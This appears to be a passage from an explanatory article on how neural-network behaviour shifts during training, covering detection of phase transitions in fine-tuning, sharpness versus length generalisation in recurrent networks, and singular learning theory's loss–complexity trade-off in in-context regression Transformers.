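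Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, report a delay of this kind, in which a model's behaviour changed later in fine-tuning than the peak in the gradient's size would suggest. They compared the distributions of the model's answers before and after each point in fine-tuning, and looked for the point where the difference was greatest. They then had a language model judge the answers on order parameters written in plain English, such as how aligned or verbose an answer is, and calculated how much of the total change each parameter captured.

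The adapter's direction therefore looks like a plausible early signal, but it has not yet had the tests that the other signals have had. To check for false alarms, one could train the same adapter on good medical advice. If b turned just as sharply, the rotation would be a feature of fine-tuning in general. To test whether the rotation plays a causal role, one could keep b pointing in its early direction and train only its length and the vector a. It is also unclear how the result carries over to ordinary pre-training, where billions of weights change at once and no single vector contains the whole update.

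### Sharpness and longer sequences

Flat solutions have long had a reputation for generalising well. A result from November 2026 goes the other way. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, trained a linear recurrent network to predict the next observation of a noisy system. The network keeps a memory h, which it updates with every observation y:

hₖ₊₁ = W₁hₖ + W₂yₖ,

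and it predicts the next observation as W₃hₖ₊₁. An observation from i steps before the latest one thus affects the prediction through the product W₃W₁ⁱW₂. Training on sequences of length T constrains these products only for i below T.

Kamber and Parhi made the memory large enough that every solution with the lowest possible training loss has the same products up to that length, but the products can differ beyond it. As in the two-weight model, the training loss does not determine OOD behaviour, but here the OOD inputs are longer sequences. Small differences in W₁ can have large effects because the network applies W₁ at every step. A component that W₁ multiplies by 1.01 grows by 17% over 16 steps and by a factor of more than 10⁴³ over 10,000.

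The networks trained on sequences of length 4, 8 and 16, and were tested on sequences of length 10,000. All the networks for a given training length started from the same weights and differed only in their learning rate. With learning rates of 0.016 and 0.017, training stayed below the edge of stability, and the networks predicted almost as well as the theoretical optimum. Every run that ended at the edge of stability failed on long sequences, where its error either settled at a higher level or grew without limit. Among these runs, higher learning rates led to flatter solutions and faster-growing errors.

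This is a counterexample to the idea that flatter solutions always generalise better, but it doesn't show that flatness caused the failure, because the learning rate changes the whole path of training. Kamber and Parhi also prove that sharpness can vary while the network's behaviour stays the same. Multiplying W₂ by a number c and dividing W₃ by c leaves every prediction unchanged, on sequences of any length, but a large enough c makes the solution as sharp as one likes.

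Sharpness cannot by itself determine OOD accuracy, because it can change without affecting any of the model's outputs. For example, a model with two weights, u and v, and loss ½(uv − 1)² fits perfectly whenever uv = 1. The sharpness of such a solution is u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although both settings compute the same function.

At a high learning rate, gradient descent can settle only at fairly flat solutions. Kamber and Parhi conjecture, but do not prove, that the flattest solutions whose memory fades slowly or grows are at least as flat as the flattest ones whose memory fades quickly. If so, raising the learning rate would exclude the networks whose memory fades quickly, which are the safe ones on long sequences.

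Many networks reach the edge of stability and still generalise, so reaching it can't serve as a warning. Kamber and Parhi contrast their result with a 2022 study by Anil and colleagues, in which large learning rates helped Transformers with longer sequences. Kamber and Parhi compared finished networks, so their main result doesn't show whether performance on long sequences got worse before or after sharpness reached its limit. Testing saved checkpoints on long sequences would answer that.

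Liu and Gurevych cite a 2023 study of ordinary classifiers by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which found that sharpness did not reliably predict the OOD performance of finished networks, even after adjusting for the scale of the weights. In the BERT experiments described earlier, the cluster a network belonged to predicted its OOD score much better than its sharpness did.

Liu and Gurevych found a more limited use for sharpness. When they unfroze layers block by block on the CIFAR image datasets, a short delay between blocks improved accuracy on noisy images, but a long one greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. Changes in sharpness early in training helped indicate when to end this gradual unfreezing. The researchers also used the trace of the Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of labels drawn from the model's own predictions.

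### Counting the solutions nearby

Sharpness describes only the steepest direction. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory is instead concerned with how much of the surrounding weight space has almost equally low loss. Its central measure is the local learning coefficient, λ (unrelated to the λ used for weight decay). In the simplest cases, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller.

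For a single weight with loss w², the interval has a width proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. With loss w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, λ is ¼. Two weights with loss w₁² + w₂² give λ = 1. In the two-weight model from the first section, only the sum of the weights affects the loss, so λ is ½ rather than 1. A solution with a lower λ needs less precise weights and is simpler in that sense.

The theory concerns Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights after seeing n examples. The free energy of a region around a solution is minus the logarithm of its total weight in that calculation, so a lower free energy means a more probable region. For large n it is approximately

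F = nL + λ ln n,

where L is the average loss at the solution. The first term grows faster than the second, so the balance between accuracy and simplicity shifts as n increases.

Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 20, while a complex one has L = 0.10 and λ = 60.

| Examples n | F, simple solution | F, complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 248 | 514 |
| 10,000 | 1,284 | 1,553 |
| 42,600 | 4,899 | 4,900 |
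| 100,000 | 11,230 | 10,691 |

The simple solution is more probable up to about 42,600 examples, where 0.01n = 40 ln n, and the complex one is more probable after that. Neither solution itself changes, but the shift is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on F. At 40,000 examples, the simple solution is more than 20 billion times as probable as the complex one, while at 45,000 the complex one is about 2 billion times as probable as the simple one.

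*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses this trade-off to explain why a general solution appears and then fades. Each training sequence contains 16 pairs of an input x and a number y. Within a sequence, y is always the same linear function of x plus noise, and the network has to predict each y from the pairs before it. The linear functions, or tasks, come from a fixed list of M.

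A network can do this in two ways. Ridge regression estimates the task from the earlier pairs alone and shrinks the estimate slightly towards zero, so it works on new tasks. The other method memorises the list and averages its M tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the earlier pairs. For example, suppose the list contains only the slopes 1 and 3, and the network is tested on a new slope of 1.7 after one noise-free pair, x = 1 and y = 1.7. With the noise level that Carroll and colleagues assumed, ridge regression estimates 1.51, while the memorising method estimates 1.02. On tasks from the list, however, the memorising method has the lower loss.

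The team trained two-layer Transformers with 2.65 million parameters on task lists of different lengths. With very short lists, the networks adopted the memorising method directly. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the networks began to memorise. With 362 or more tasks, the networks approached ridge regression and stayed close to it.

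The free-energy formula gives a reason for this pattern. A longer list makes the memorising solution more complex and reduces its advantage in loss, because ridge regression becomes a better approximation. The simple solution should then stay ahead for longer. To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated λ by letting the weights wander near a trained solution and measuring how much the loss rose on average:

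λ̂ = nβ(average nearby loss − loss at the solution),

where β controls how far the weights can wander. For networks that had memorised their lists, the estimate increased with the length of the list and passed the value for ridge regression at about the length where the temporary solution began to appear. This agrees with the explanation, but the estimate unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks. The team suggests that the longer lists may not have been fully memorised.

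These estimates don't provide early warning of a shift, because they come from networks that had finished training. The value for ridge regression also comes from networks trained on much longer lists than the networks in which ridge regression faded. Changing the length of the list is an intervention, but it changes the loss and the complexity together. A more direct test would be to estimate λ throughout one run and see whether it rises before the loss on new tasks does.

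The formula also predicts that, with enough examples, a network trained on any finite list of tasks should end up memorising them, because memorising gives a slightly lower loss. Yet the networks trained on 362 or more tasks kept using ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues mention limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to learn, and a real difference between Bayesian inference and neural-network training as possible reasons.

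That last possibility is the main objection to applying the theory here. A Bayesian calculation compares all regions of weight space at once, but gradient descent follows a single path and can stay near a solution simply because no downhill route leads away from it. The number of training steps is also not the same as the number of examples, n.

Carroll and colleagues accept that they have no theory connecting the Bayesian results to gradient training. But they note that earlier studies of small autoencoders and language models found changes during training that resembled the Bayesian ones, and that in dynamical systems generally, degenerate points influence nearby paths. They therefore propose that gradient training follows a separate, still unknown principle that also depends on loss and λ. The networks on intermediate lists are consistent with such a principle, but the resemblance doesn't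 establish that gradient descent trades off loss against λ as the formula does.

Even in its Bayesian form, the formula does not account for the other two patterns of change. In grokking, the general solution is simpler than the memorising one and fits the training data about equally well. If the losses are equal, the simpler solution has the lower free energy at every n, so the formula does not explain why memorisation comes first. Carroll and colleagues note that the smaller terms omitted from the formula could explain this order. Repeated switching is even harder to explain, because n/ln n always increases when n is above 2.72, so two solutions with fixed L and λ can change places only once as the number of examples grows.
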